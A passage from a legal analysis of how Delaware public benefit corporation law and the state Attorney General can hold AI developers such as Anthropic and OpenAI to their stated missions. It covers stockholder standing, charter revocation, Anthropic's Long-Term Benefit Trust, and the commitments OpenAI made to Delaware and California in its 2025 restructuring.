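For example, suppose a board can release a model in March or spend three more months testing it and lose $500 million in sales. If the directors study the test results, have no conflict of interest and choose March for reasons a sensible person could accept, they meet the standard, even if most outside experts would have waited. Owning the company's stock does not by itself create a conflict.

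Even directors who fail to balance these interests are unlikely to owe damages. Delaware companies can exempt their directors from damages for careless decisions, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365(c), a failure to balance counts as neither unless the director had a conflict or the charter says otherwise. A stockholder who won such a case would probably get a court order but no money. David Yosifon's 2025 essay "Director Primacy Is Taken to the Hilt in the Public Benefit Corporation" is listed on the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *public benefit corporation* page. Director primacy is the idea that directors, rather than stockholders, should have the final say over what a company does.

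A PBC must also send its stockholders a statement about its public benefit at least once every two years. The statement must give the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company did. But the board picks the objectives and standards, so an AI developer could measure its success by the number of safety papers it published and report a good year after cutting its testing budget in half. The statute doesn't require the company to publish the statement or get an outside certification, though the charter or bylaws may require either.

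#### Who can sue, and how many shares they need

Section 367 limits lawsuits over the balancing duty to plaintiffs who own, individually or together, "at least 2% of the corporation's outstanding shares". If the company is listed on a national stock exchange, the threshold is the lesser of that percentage or shares worth at least $2 million. The $2 million threshold is lower once the company's outstanding stock is worth more than $100 million.

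The limit applies to individual suits, derivative suits (in which a stockholder sues on the company's behalf) and "any other type of action". The section had the heading "Derivative suits" in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), so the legislature appears to have widened it since. Section 327 also generally requires plaintiffs in a derivative suit to have owned stock when the wrong took place, so a campaign group usually cannot buy shares after a scandal and bring a derivative suit over it.

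#### The vote to stop being a PBC

Under the current subchapter, a company can drop PBC status through an ordinary charter amendment, which needs the approval of the board and of a majority of the outstanding voting stock, unless the charter requires more.

Until 2020, section 363 required a two-thirds vote for a corporation to give up its PBC status. The legislature then removed that rule, and section 363 now only prohibits mergers between PBCs and nonprofit nonstock corporations. The Grunin Center's *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2024–25* (2025) describes the 2020 changes as a way to make it easier for publicly held companies to become PBCs. The changes also made it easier to stop being a PBC, which weakens the form as a long-term commitment to safety.

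### Nobody sues on the public's behalf

The PBC subchapter does not mention the Attorney General. She does not receive the biennial statement, and a company does not need her consent to change or give up its public benefit. This seems deliberate, because the legislature has named her elsewhere in the corporation law when it wanted her involved. For example, under section 273, anyone who petitions the court to dissolve a joint venture that is a charitable nonstock corporation must send her a copy within a week.

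The people who are supposed to benefit cannot sue to enforce the public benefit either. Under Section 365(b), directors owe a person no duty just because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone injured by a product can still sue under ordinary injury law. But someone who thinks an AI developer is neglecting humanity has no claim on that basis, even if the charter names humanity as the beneficiary. The Attorney General represents the beneficiaries of a charity, but the PBC statute gives no one that role.

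By August 2016, 30 states and the District of Columbia had authorized benefit corporations, according to a Gibson Dunn article on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Most of their laws also leave enforcement to people inside the company.

Minnesota gives a state official a larger role. Its PBCs must file a benefit report with the secretary of state every year, and a company that doesn't file loses its PBC status but can continue as an ordinary corporation. This is a modest check because it depends only on filing, so a company could keep its status by submitting a flattering account of a bad year.

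Still, Minnesota's penalty suits the problem much better than anything available in Delaware. In Minnesota, a company that neglects the duties of a PBC loses the right to call itself one, and its customers and employees are largely unaffected. Delaware has no procedure for taking away PBC status alone, so its Attorney General would have to ask a court to revoke the whole charter.

### Anthropic, a PBC with no charity above it

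The Attorney General can influence the OpenAI PBC through its parent charity. She cannot do this with Anthropic, so what she can do about Anthropic depends much more on the PBC rules.

Anthropic's charter names its public benefit as "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) places this clause beside similar statements by Google DeepMind, on a web page, and by OpenAI, in the OpenAI Charter. Only Anthropic's statement comes from a certificate of incorporation and therefore forms part of a company's agreement with the State.

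The clause has changed before. Willison (2026) compared copies of Anthropic's certificates that Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained from Delaware. In the first, from 2021, the company promised to develop AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions have the present wording. The new wording does not seem weaker, but the change shows that the company can revise its stated benefit without asking any official whether the new version is as good as the old.

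#### What Anthropic told investors

In its S-1 filing of October 2026, Anthropic told investors that PBC law requires it to balance the three interests in section 365. Anthropic's earlier *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the law as permitting directors to do so. Both descriptions are fair, because the statute requires balancing but gives directors so much discretion that in practice the requirement works more like permission.

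Anthropic has acknowledged that the PBC form does not make directors directly accountable to the public, and it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust partly for that reason. The S-1 describes the trust as an independent body of financially disinterested trustees meant to help ensure that the company balances its goals responsibly. The trust holds a special class of stock that generally lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors.

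The founders also have considerable power. Through a company they own, they hold 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, explains how this affects the seven-member board:

- The trust elects three directors directly.
- Other stockholders elect three, and the founders have a majority of those votes.
- The trust nominates the seventh, but the company cannot appoint or remove that director without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control.

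Stavros Gadinis, a Berkeley law professor, told Ortutay that the trust cannot decide how directors run the company from day to day and may not be able to remove a majority of them. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reports that the filing also warns that ordinary voting stockholders may find it hard to replace directors.

#### Who could take Anthropic to court

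Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made it much easier for stockholders to meet the threshold in section 367. The shares opened at $111.50, which briefly valued the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). Plaintiffs would otherwise need 2% of the company, worth about $40 billion at that value, but because Anthropic is now listed, they need only $2,000,000 worth of shares, or about 18,000 shares at the opening price. Most pension funds and some individuals could afford that.

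Section 367 bases the right to sue on shares rather than votes, so the founders cannot use their voting majority to block a suit. The trust gets its power over Anthropic from choosing directors, but it may not qualify to sue. It holds a single share that it cannot sell and that carries no financial rights, so the share probably has no market value.

Stockholders may not want to sue, however. An investor who would accept less revenue for more caution can bring a case, but most people buy shares to make money. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test of Anthropic's commitment will come if the public benefit becomes costly. Stockholders would then have the least financial reason to defend it.

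The founders and a majority of the board could together end Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation, unless the company's charter gives another group of stockholders a say. The founders have 50.1% of the votes, while the trust's special stock carries no vote on general matters. The trust's best protection is its influence over who sits on the board.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the trust as a purpose trust, which trustees manage for a stated purpose instead of for particular beneficiaries. If a court decided that this purpose was charitable, the Attorney General might be able to supervise the trust itself and act if the trustees neglected the purpose. No court seems to have considered this. Even if she succeeded, she could at most make the trustees use their powers, which do not include running Anthropic.

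### Can a PBC lose its charter for neglecting its benefit?

Section 284 applies to "any corporation", which includes public benefit corporations (PBCs). Section 361 makes PBCs subject to the whole corporation law, except where the PBC rules add to or differ from it. The legislature did not exclude PBCs when it rewrote section 284 in 2018, although they had existed for five years.

No reported Delaware decision has considered whether neglecting a public benefit is a misuse of corporate powers or privileges, so the Attorney General and the corporation would both have to argue from general principles.

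#### The argument for revocation

The Attorney General's argument would begin with the word "privileges" in section 284, because a PBC has some privileges that an ordinary corporation lacks. It can present itself to customers, employees and legislators as a company with a legal commitment to the public. Its directors can also turn down profit for the sake of its public benefit with much less fear of a stockholder lawsuit.

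Gadinis illustrated the second advantage with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. He argued that the price was so high that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the platform. A PBC's directors would have had more freedom to refuse.

The State gives companies these advantages on the condition that they balance the three interests. If a company uses the PBC label to attract staff and resist regulation while its board ignores its public benefit, the Attorney General can compare it to a sham nonprofit such as Decimo Club, because both take the advantages of a corporate form without accepting its obligations.

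The Attorney General could also argue that the public suffers if anyone can use the public benefit corporation label without consequences, because honest companies then cannot use it to show that they are different.

#### The objections

The company would point first to the directors' discretion. The law does not specify how much weight directors should give the benefit, and a benefit as broad as Anthropic's is compatible with almost any business plan. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, Anthropic's founders believe the company can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. On that view, releasing a model early to keep up with a competitor could serve the benefit. A judge would be very reluctant to call this belief wrong.

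This objection is strong against a claim that directors struck the wrong balance, but much weaker against a claim that they never tried to strike one. Section 365(b) protects an "informed" decision, and a board that has not discussed the benefit for years has made no such decision. Moreover, the protection covers directors' duties to the company and its stockholders, and does not mention the company's obligations to the State.

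The company would next argue that the legislature gave enforcement to stockholders. Section 367 sets an ownership threshold for "any" action to enforce the balancing duty, and the Attorney General owns no shares. If she could bring the same complaint under section 284, she would avoid that threshold. Section 361 may help the company, because the PBC rules prevail over the general law where the two differ.

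The Attorney General can reasonably answer that a revocation suit does not enforce the balancing duty, because it ends the company instead of ordering the directors to do better. The Delaware Constitution also requires the legislature to provide for revocation in cases of abuse or misuse, and a court should hesitate to read section 367, a rule about stockholder lawsuits, as an exception to that requirement. But this answer works only if she proves something worse than poor balancing. Otherwise, her case would look like the suits that section 367 restricts, but with a harsher penalty.

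Finally, the company would say that the comparison with a nonprofit fails. Decimo Club had taken advantages reserved for nonprofits, whereas a PBC pays the same taxes as any other business corporation, so the public loses no tax revenue if the company turns out to be selfish. A PBC is also a business by definition and may make as much profit as it can while balancing the other interests.

The Attorney General can rely on the other advantages instead, but they are smaller. An ordinary company can also call itself responsible and can usually find a business reason for caution. The legislature also lets PBCs drop their status by an ordinary amendment. Since a PBC's stockholders could turn it into an ordinary corporation at their next meeting, it is hard to argue that it deserves to lose its charter for behaving like one.

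#### Which side is stronger

The company usually has the stronger case. If its board considered the public benefit but gave it little weight, an Attorney General who sued under section 284 would almost certainly lose.

The Attorney General would have a serious case only if the company's commitment was a complete pretense. Suppose a developer with Anthropic's benefit clause never sends its stockholders a benefit statement. Its board minutes do not mention safety for four years, and executives write to each other that the PBC label is there to keep regulators away. Meanwhile, the company cites its legal duty to humanity when it lobbies against safety legislation. A judge could well call this misuse of a privilege, but might still refuse to revoke the charter because the company could offer to start complying or to give up its PBC status. Evidence of fraud or of danger to the public would make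 that offer much less persuasive.

Nothing public suggests that Anthropic resembles this developer.

### Narrower options

The Attorney General could use the reporting rules to build a case, because it is much easier to prove that a company sent no statement within two years than that its board gave humanity's interests too little weight. Missing reports would not justify revocation by themselves, but they would support a claim that the company had ignored its duties as a PBC.

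Stockholders can probably sue over a missing report more easily than over poor balancing, because the threshold in section 367 applies only to the balancing duty. If a court ordered the report by a peremptory writ of mandamus and the company defied the writ, section 323 could require the Attorney General to seek forfeiture of the charter. This is unlikely, since any sensible company would send the report, but it is the only way a stockholder's complaint about a PBC could compel the Attorney General to act.

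False statements give the Attorney General a firmer basis for a lawsuit. If a PBC told customers in Delaware that it had completed safety tests it had not done, consumer protection law might apply. Securities law also prohibits a company that sells shares to the public from misleading investors about important facts. Gadinis expects Anthropic's listing to produce much more information about the company, partly because investors will ask questions, and the Attorney General could use that information too.

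The Attorney General can also negotiate commitments from a company that needs something from her. OpenAI's restructuring gave her that opportunity because it involved a charity, and the resulting terms cover the OpenAI PBC. Anthropic did not need her approval to sell its shares.

### Whether public enforcement would help

Several legal scholars doubt that the PBC form does much to hold AI companies to their missions. Weiss (2026), in the Arizona State Law Journal, questions whether alternative business forms add much to what ordinary corporations can already do, including letting managers put the public interest first. Gadinis (2026), writing in Fortune about Anthropic's share sale, argues that the company's mission "needs machinery". Part of Lévesque's report covers ways to enforce the mission, which Lévesque treats as a separate problem from corporate structure.

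These criticisms support some outside check but do not show that the Attorney General should provide it. Proposals for state attorneys general to oversee benefit corporations predate the dispute about AI and were a response to companies that might use the label to attract customers willing to pay more for ethical products. In such cases, an official can compare the company's claims with its practices. Deciding whether an AI developer has served humanity's long-term interests is far harder, and Delaware's Attorney General has no special expertise in it.

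One can also argue against giving anyone strong power to protect a company's mission. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Fried and co-authors on the "Ben & Jerry's risk", the danger that people with this power will harm investors and damage the mission as well. When Unilever bought the ice cream company in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. An Attorney General with a general power to correct a PBC's priorities could create a similar problem. She might force a cautious AI developer to delay a model while a less careful competitor, perhaps one chartered in another state, released its own.

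That objection is much weaker against a limited power. Delaware could require PBCs to publish their benefit statements and file them with the Attorney General. It could also let her ask the Court of Chancery to remove a company's PBC status if the company persistently failed to report or lied. She would not have to decide how much safety testing is enough. A company that lost its status would keep its charter and its business, but it could no longer claim that the law required it to consider the public.

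## The review of OpenAI's restructuring, 2024–2025

Attorney General Jennings obtained OpenAI's October 2025 commitments without filing a lawsuit. She reviewed the restructuring in her role overseeing charities, as the representative of "all of humanity", and not under section 284.

OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit in 2015. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In 2019 it added a for-profit business under the nonprofit's control, and Microsoft invested its first $1 billion. By 2024 Microsoft and other investors wanted changes to this structure, and OpenAI's plan to satisfy them led to the review.

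### How Delaware courts shaped the Attorney General's role

In *Trustees of New Castle Common v. Gordy* (1952), the Supreme Court of Delaware had to decide whether a corporation that managed land for a charitable trust had the power to sell some of it, as it had agreed to do. The only parties were the corporation and the buyers, and the justices assumed that both wanted the sale upheld. On their own initiative, the justices declined to rule until the Attorney General had joined the case and had a chance to be heard. The decision allowed him to be heard in lawsuits about charities but did not settle who could start one.

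That question came up after the aviation magnate Howard Hughes died in 1976. Hughes had founded a medical research charity in Delaware in 1953 and made himself its sole trustee. He named no successor, which left an executive committee in charge. The Attorney General and the administrator of Hughes's estate sued together in 1978 to have the court appoint a new trustee. The committee responded by amending the charter to abolish the trustee's office.

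In *Wier v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1979), Marvel, who had been the judge in the 1954 revocation suit and was by then Chancellor, dismissed the administrator from the case. He held that the Attorney General has the exclusive power to sue to enforce charitable trusts, because a charity might face endless litigation if any beneficiary could sue. He also accepted that donors who have given up all interest in a gift have no standing to control its use.

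The Attorney General continued alone and won. Brown (1984), in *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute*, found that Hughes had never approved the bylaw sentence the committee relied on. He declared the charter amendment void and concluded that the court would have to appoint the new trustees. The charity owned all the stock of Hughes Aircraft, a defense company with about 64,300 employees and $4.4 billion in sales in 1982. The case shows that an Attorney General can change who ultimately controls a large business by suing the charity that owns it.

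#### Oberly v. Kirby

The leading decision on deals between a charity and its own directors is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Oberly v. Kirby* (Walsh, 1991). It concerned a family foundation, the F.M. Kirby Foundation, which had 80% of its assets in stock in a company called Alleghany. In 1985 the foundation exchanged those shares for American Express shares that Alleghany owned. Fred Kirby was both president of the foundation's board and chairman of Alleghany. All four of the foundation's directors owned large blocks of Alleghany stock, so they had a personal interest in a deal that favored Alleghany.

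The Attorney General wanted the court to apply trust law, which prohibits nearly all self-dealing by trustees. The court instead applied the more flexible rules of corporate law. Under these rules, a deal in which a charity's directors have an interest can stand if an independent committee approves it or if the directors prove in court that it was entirely fair, in both the price and their conduct.

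Walsh also compared a charity's beneficiaries to stockholders, but said only the Attorney General can speak for them. The office "holds the power and bears the duty" of taking an unapproved deal to court if it seems harmful to the charity. An Attorney General who does not challenge such a deal "would effectively ratify it" for the beneficiaries.

The Attorney General lost the case because the trial judge had found that the foundation got a better price than it could have obtained elsewhere. The court also warned that judges cannot second-guess the wisdom of a charity's apparently valid decisions. However, directors have a special duty to advance the charity's goals and protect its assets, and they have no authority to take an action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to those goals.

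OpenAI's plan had some of the features that exposed the Kirby deal to challenge. The nonprofit would give up rights over a valuable business to the benefit of private investors, and Sam Altman, who ran the business, sat on the nonprofit's board. Unless independent directors had approved the terms, an Attorney General who sued could have required the board to prove the terms were fair. *Kirby* also suggests that an Attorney General's decision not to object has legal weight, because it comes close to approving the deal on humanity's behalf.

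### From the first letter to the reversal

According to The Markup (2025), the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen repeatedly asked the Attorneys General of Delaware and California to investigate OpenAI after the nonprofit's board fired Altman in November 2023. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had fired him left the board. Jennings opened her review on October 9, 2024, after news reports that OpenAI planned to convert the nonprofit into a for-profit PBC.

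Axios' *OpenAI's for-profit plan questioned by Delaware Attorney General* (2024) quotes the Attorney General's letter to OpenAI's lawyers. She asked to review the terms of any deal before it closed, and wrote that the beneficiaries had an interest in keeping charitable assets from passing into private hands without "due consideration". Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, replied that the nonprofit would continue to exist and receive full value for its stake in the business, but he did not say that it would keep control.

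California became involved at about the same time because OpenAI has its headquarters there. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI in Regulator Talks to Become For-Profit Company* (2024) reported early talks between OpenAI and the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, and predicted that regulators would examine how the company, then worth $157 billion, valued its intellectual property.

OpenAI published its plan in December 2024. A PBC would run the business, while the nonprofit would hire its own staff and pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics that includes a former OpenAI employee, points out in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority stockholder. Jennings's influence over how OpenAI develops AI depends on the nonprofit's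 control, so the plan would also have ended most of that influence.

#### Musk's lawsuit and the other objectors

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs a competing AI developer, had sued to block the conversion. The Delaware Attorney General disclosed an investigation in a friend-of-the-court brief to the federal court in California (Law360, *Delaware Attorney General Discloses Investigation Into OpenAI Organizational Move*, 2025). Musk's side answered that the investigation was welcome but late, and that it could not protect the plaintiffs' interests in any case (Mealey's, *Musk Says Delaware's Sudden Interest In OpenAI Comes Too Late*, 2025).

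In March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to stop the conversion. Her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* denied a request by Musk, his associate Shivon Zilis and his company xAI to bar OpenAI from various business activities. She called it a toss-up whether Musk's early emails with OpenAI's founders had created a charitable trust, and offered a quick trial on the question. OpenAI could go ahead for the time being, but with that serious legal question unresolved.

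Other objections went directly to the Attorneys General. Meta wrote to Bonta in December 2024 that the conversion would let start-ups enjoy a nonprofit's tax privileges until they began to make money. In April 2025, labor leaders and nonprofits petitioned both states to protect OpenAI's charitable assets, and a second petition followed later that month, as MarketBeat reported. Meta and Musk both competed with OpenAI and stood to gain from delay, which was part of the reason Bonta declined to join Musk's lawsuit. Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that Bonta told Musk that Musk seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes. Musk had led a $97 billion bid for control of OpenAI in February. His lawyer replied that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed the same.

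#### May to October 2025

On May 5, 2025, OpenAI dropped the plan to remove the nonprofit's control. It would still create a PBC, but the nonprofit would control it. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes this reversal to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta. Their pressure very likely mattered, since they could have sued. But the petitions and Musk's lawsuit also put pressure on OpenAI to keep the nonprofit in control, and no public evidence shows how much each contributed.

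The critics were not satisfied, because the new plan also removed the caps on investors' profits. Under the caps, profits above a certain level would have gone to the nonprofit. OpenAI (2025) answered their petition in a May 15 letter to Bonta. It said that it was complying with all its legal obligations and that many of the critics' arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts".

Jennings hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser, the investment bank Moelis & Company. Zeff (2025), in *Delaware attorney general reportedly hires a bank to evaluate OpenAI’s restructuring plan*, noted in late May that an independent valuation could prolong the process. Jennings had her adviser before OpenAI's deal closed, whereas in *Kirby* the foundation had never obtained an investment bank's opinion that its deal was fair, and the Attorney General had to ask a court to order one after the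 fact.

In September, Jennings and Bonta wrote to OpenAI with "serious concerns" about ChatGPT's safety, especially for children and teenagers. They had just met its lawyers, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. Product safety is normally a matter for consumer law, but OpenAI had a strong reason to respond well while the same two officials were deciding whether to oppose its restructuring.

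OpenAI gave California formal notice of the final deal on October 10 and 13. California signed a memorandum of understanding dated October 27. Jennings announced her Statement of No Objection on October 28, and OpenAI completed the restructuring that day. The nonprofit received 26% of the PBC, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft received about 27%, worth $135 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*.

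### Why a possible lawsuit was enough

Jennings never had to sue, because a long delay could have forced OpenAI to return billions of dollars to its investors. Axios reported in October 2024 that OpenAI had promised investors they could get their money back if it did not convert within two years.

Lawsuits over charities can last much longer than the two years OpenAI had. The Hughes case took more than five years to reach a post-trial decision, and the Kirby dispute lasted from August 1986 to June 1991. The Court of Chancery can move much faster when a deal is pending, but a trial and an appeal could still have taken up much of the two years, and the investors would have had to decide whether to wait. A suit could therefore have caused OpenAI serious difficulty even if the Attorney General eventually lost.

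Her exclusive right to sue for the beneficiaries also made an agreement with her more valuable to OpenAI, which would have gained little by settling with one person if thousands could have brought the same claim. Its settlement with two officials removed most of the risk that someone would challenge the deal as a breach of the nonprofit's duties, although Musk's lawsuit continued.

The threat had limits. The investors could have agreed to extend the deadline, and *Kirby* shows that a court may find a deal fair even when every director has a conflict of interest. A failed restructuring might also have harmed the charity, since its stake was valuable only while the business could raise money. Jennings therefore had good reasons to prefer an agreement too.

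This kind of leverage depends on the company needing something by a certain date. Jennings had it because OpenAI wanted to change a charity's rights, but she would not have had it over an AI developer that was just training its next model.

### What OpenAI promised Delaware

The Delaware Department of Justice announced eight commitments as conditions of the Statement of No Objection. The California Attorney General (2025) agreed to very similar terms in a memorandum with the OpenAI nonprofit, and the memorandum often describes them in more detail.

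The nonprofit keeps control of the PBC. It alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can remove them. According to Not For Private Gain, the other stockholders can also remove directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The California memorandum adds that the nonprofit's control lasts only while it holds a special class of shares, Class N, and that the nonprofit's board decides whether to give them up.

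OpenAI also agreed that the PBC's mission would be identical to the nonprofit's and that the PBC would use the principles in the OpenAI Charter, a statement the company published in 2018. In one of those principles, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the OpenAI Charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But Not For Private Gain notes that the promise to assist such a project is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation and argues that it would have to be there to bind the company legally.

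The third commitment requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission, not the stockholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security issues. The directors of an ordinary PBC could weigh the sales lost to further safety testing against the public benefit, but OpenAI's directors must ignore those lost sales.

This rule is in the PBC's certificate of incorporation. It applies only to safety and security issues, which will sometimes be hard to distinguish from other business matters. For example, a decision about how much computing power to give safety researchers could count as a safety issue or as ordinary budgeting. Not For Private Gain argues that the rule should also explicitly cover other decisions in which profit and the mission may conflict, such as lobbying.

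Under the fourth commitment, the Safety and Security Committee remains a committee of the nonprofit's board. The fifth requires the committee's chair to be a director of the nonprofit but not of the PBC. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who already chaired the committee, stayed on. As chair, he may attend all meetings of the PBC's board and its committees, and he receives everything its directors regularly get, along with any additional information they get about safety and security. The other committee members may serve on both boards.

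The nonprofit also gets access to the PBC's research, intellectual property, models and staff. Under California's version, the PBC must provide reasonable support without charge, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what the nonprofit needs. The stated purpose is to advance the mission generally, but this access could help the nonprofit check the company's claims about its own models.

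Within a year of the deal, the nonprofit had to have at least two directors who did not serve on the PBC's board. Kolter counted as one, so OpenAI needed one more.

OpenAI must tell the Attorney General in advance about significant changes to its corporate governance. This gives her time to object or go to court before a change takes effect, but it does not give her a veto.

### What the Safety and Security Committee can stop

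The committee may oversee and review OpenAI's safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment". Training is part of development, so the committee can examine how OpenAI trains a model. It can also demand "mitigation measures" from the company. These range "up to and including" a halt to a model's release, and the committee can insist on one although the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

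The commitments therefore specify a power to halt the release of models, but neither the Delaware announcement nor the California memorandum mentions a power to halt training.

Suppose tests showed a serious danger in a model OpenAI was still training. The committee could clearly stop the company from selling access to the finished model or publishing its weights. It could also investigate whether the company was protecting the weights from theft during training. If it ordered the company to stop training, OpenAI's executives could argue that "up to and including" means the committee can do no more than halt a release.

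The committee could respond that "mitigation measures" is a broad phrase and that the surrounding terms do not exclude a pause in training. It could also cite the California memorandum, which requires a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Since the memorandum links those actions to development as well as deployment, the right might cover a training run.

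But the approval right must be "consistent with current practice", meaning practice before the restructuring, and the text does not describe that practice. It refers to a resolution of the nonprofit's board dated September 15, 2024, which Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish. Unless that resolution or the contract explicitly covers training, a power to stop training is only a plausible reading of the approval right.

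It is also unclear what counts as a release. A developer can use a model internally to write code or do research long before customers see it. Such use fits the word "deployment" better than "release", so the committee can review it but may lack clear power to forbid it. A dangerous model could cause harm at that stage, for example if someone stole it.

The announced terms do not require the committee to use its power, even where that power is clear. Not For Private Gain expresses doubt that part-time directors can supervise a company with thousands of employees unless they have full-time staff and outside experts. It also calls for the committee to keep written records of how it reaches important decisions, made at the time of those decisions.

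In principle, the Attorney General could act if the committee approved the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, because its members owe duties to the charity. *Kirby* suggests, however, that a judge would be reluctant to overrule the committee if it had read the test results and had a defensible reason for its approval. The Attorney General would have a much better case if the members had never looked at the results, or if their own records showed that they had put revenue first.

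### How the California memorandum compares

The Statement of No Objection contains more than the eight commitments in the announcement. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions to the two states, and its notes match most paragraphs of the Delaware document with paragraphs in California's. It quotes both documents on what directors may consider in safety decisions, and the wording is nearly identical. The notes match paragraphs by subject, so other paragraphs may differ in detail.

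| Subject | Terms in the California memorandum | Matching Delaware paragraph, according to Not For Private Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committee's approval right | Set by a contract between the nonprofit and the PBC, with a copy to the Attorney General | 7 |
| Second director outside the PBC's board | A current nonprofit director, within one year | 12 |
| Independent directors | A majority of the PBC's board, which judges their independence itself | 13 |
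| Public reports on the mission | At least once a year | 15 |
| Meetings with the Attorney General | Senior PBC staff quarterly; members of a nonprofit board committee twice a year | 16 |
| Notice of major changes | At least 21 days | 17 |
| Outside experts | The Attorney General may hire them to review major changes, at the nonprofit's expense | 18 |
| Training on conflicting duties | Yearly, for directors who sit on both boards | 19 |
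| Headquarters | The nonprofit and the PBC stay in California | None cited |
| Charitable assets in California | The nonprofit must use them for its charitable purpose | None cited |

The two terms with no Delaware counterpart reflect California's interests. Bonta's authority came from a California law that covers out-of-state charities if they do business or hold assets in California, whereas Jennings's came from the nonprofit's Delaware charter. California also had jobs and tax revenue to protect, and its memorandum mentions thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in economic benefits. But OpenAI's promise to stay in California is subject to its directors' duties under Delaware law, so it could leave if its boards concluded that the mission required it.

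Delaware and California word the requirement for the second director slightly differently. Delaware's announcement calls for two nonprofit directors who are not on the PBC's board, without specifying who. California expects a current director to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Appointing an outsider would satisfy Delaware's version but perhaps not California's.

California's notice requirement covers a change of control of the PBC, a change to its mission, a reduction in the nonprofit's special rights, and a move of either headquarters out of the state. A notice must include all the important facts to be complete. The memorandum doesn't require notice before OpenAI trains or releases a particular model, so the Attorney General is more likely to hear about one at the regular meetings.

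The memorandum also protects California if OpenAI gave it false information. Bonta's decision not to object was conditional on OpenAI having disclosed all important facts, and he reserved all his rights. Disputes go to a state court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone.

### Critics and defenders

Not For Private Gain considers the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. Its main concern is that the same people run both organizations. At closing, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the PBC's board. If they think mainly as directors of the business, the nonprofit's power to appoint and dismiss PBC directors means very little, because they would be supervising themselves.

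Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. That overlooks the board's dismissal of Altman in 2023, but Altman's quick return supports Weissman's broader point. A legal right to control a company may be of little use if investors and staff refuse to accept the board's decisions.

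Taylor answered that the nonprofit "remains in control" and now has major resources. The separate committee chair, the second outside director and the yearly training respond to the problem of overlapping boards, but none removes it. The rule that directors may consider only the mission in safety decisions probably helps more, since it applies whichever board they are sitting on. It still relies on directors to admit that a decision is about safety, even when doing so could badly hurt the company.

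The critics also object to what the nonprofit gave up. OpenAI had reserved AGI for the nonprofit to govern and excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights. Under the new terms, the nonprofit has no special right over AGI beyond its safety powers and its power to choose directors. It also lost its claim to profits above the caps.

In return, the nonprofit got its 26% stake and a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The stake is much larger than its earlier one, which was about 2% according to press reports, but the nonprofit lost its claim to profits above the caps, which could have been worth far more if AGI turned out to be extremely profitable. OpenAI has not published the details of the caps or the number of shares in the warrant, so outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange was fair. Moelis advised Jennings on this.

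The warrant also creates a conflict of interest. Because the nonprofit's wealth depends on rapid growth, it has a reason to want models released quickly, yet its own committee decides whether to stop a release. The committee's members must disregard stockholders' financial interests, but the nonprofit can use the money for its mission, so they might persuade themselves that a faster release serves that mission.

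Marc Toberoff, Musk's lead lawyer, argued in Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) that the Attorneys General "cannot sanitize OpenAI’s unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal". The charge of haste is weak because the review had lasted more than a year and had already led OpenAI to abandon one plan.

Toberoff's legal point is stronger. An agreement with the Attorney General can settle the beneficiaries' claims, but Musk was suing over promises he claimed OpenAI had made to him as a donor. The California memorandum says it does not decide anyone's rights in other litigation. Delaware law would probably not have helped Musk, because *Wier* denies standing to donors who have given up their interest in a gift, but the federal judge in the California case had been willing to treat him as having standing when she ruled on his injunction request.

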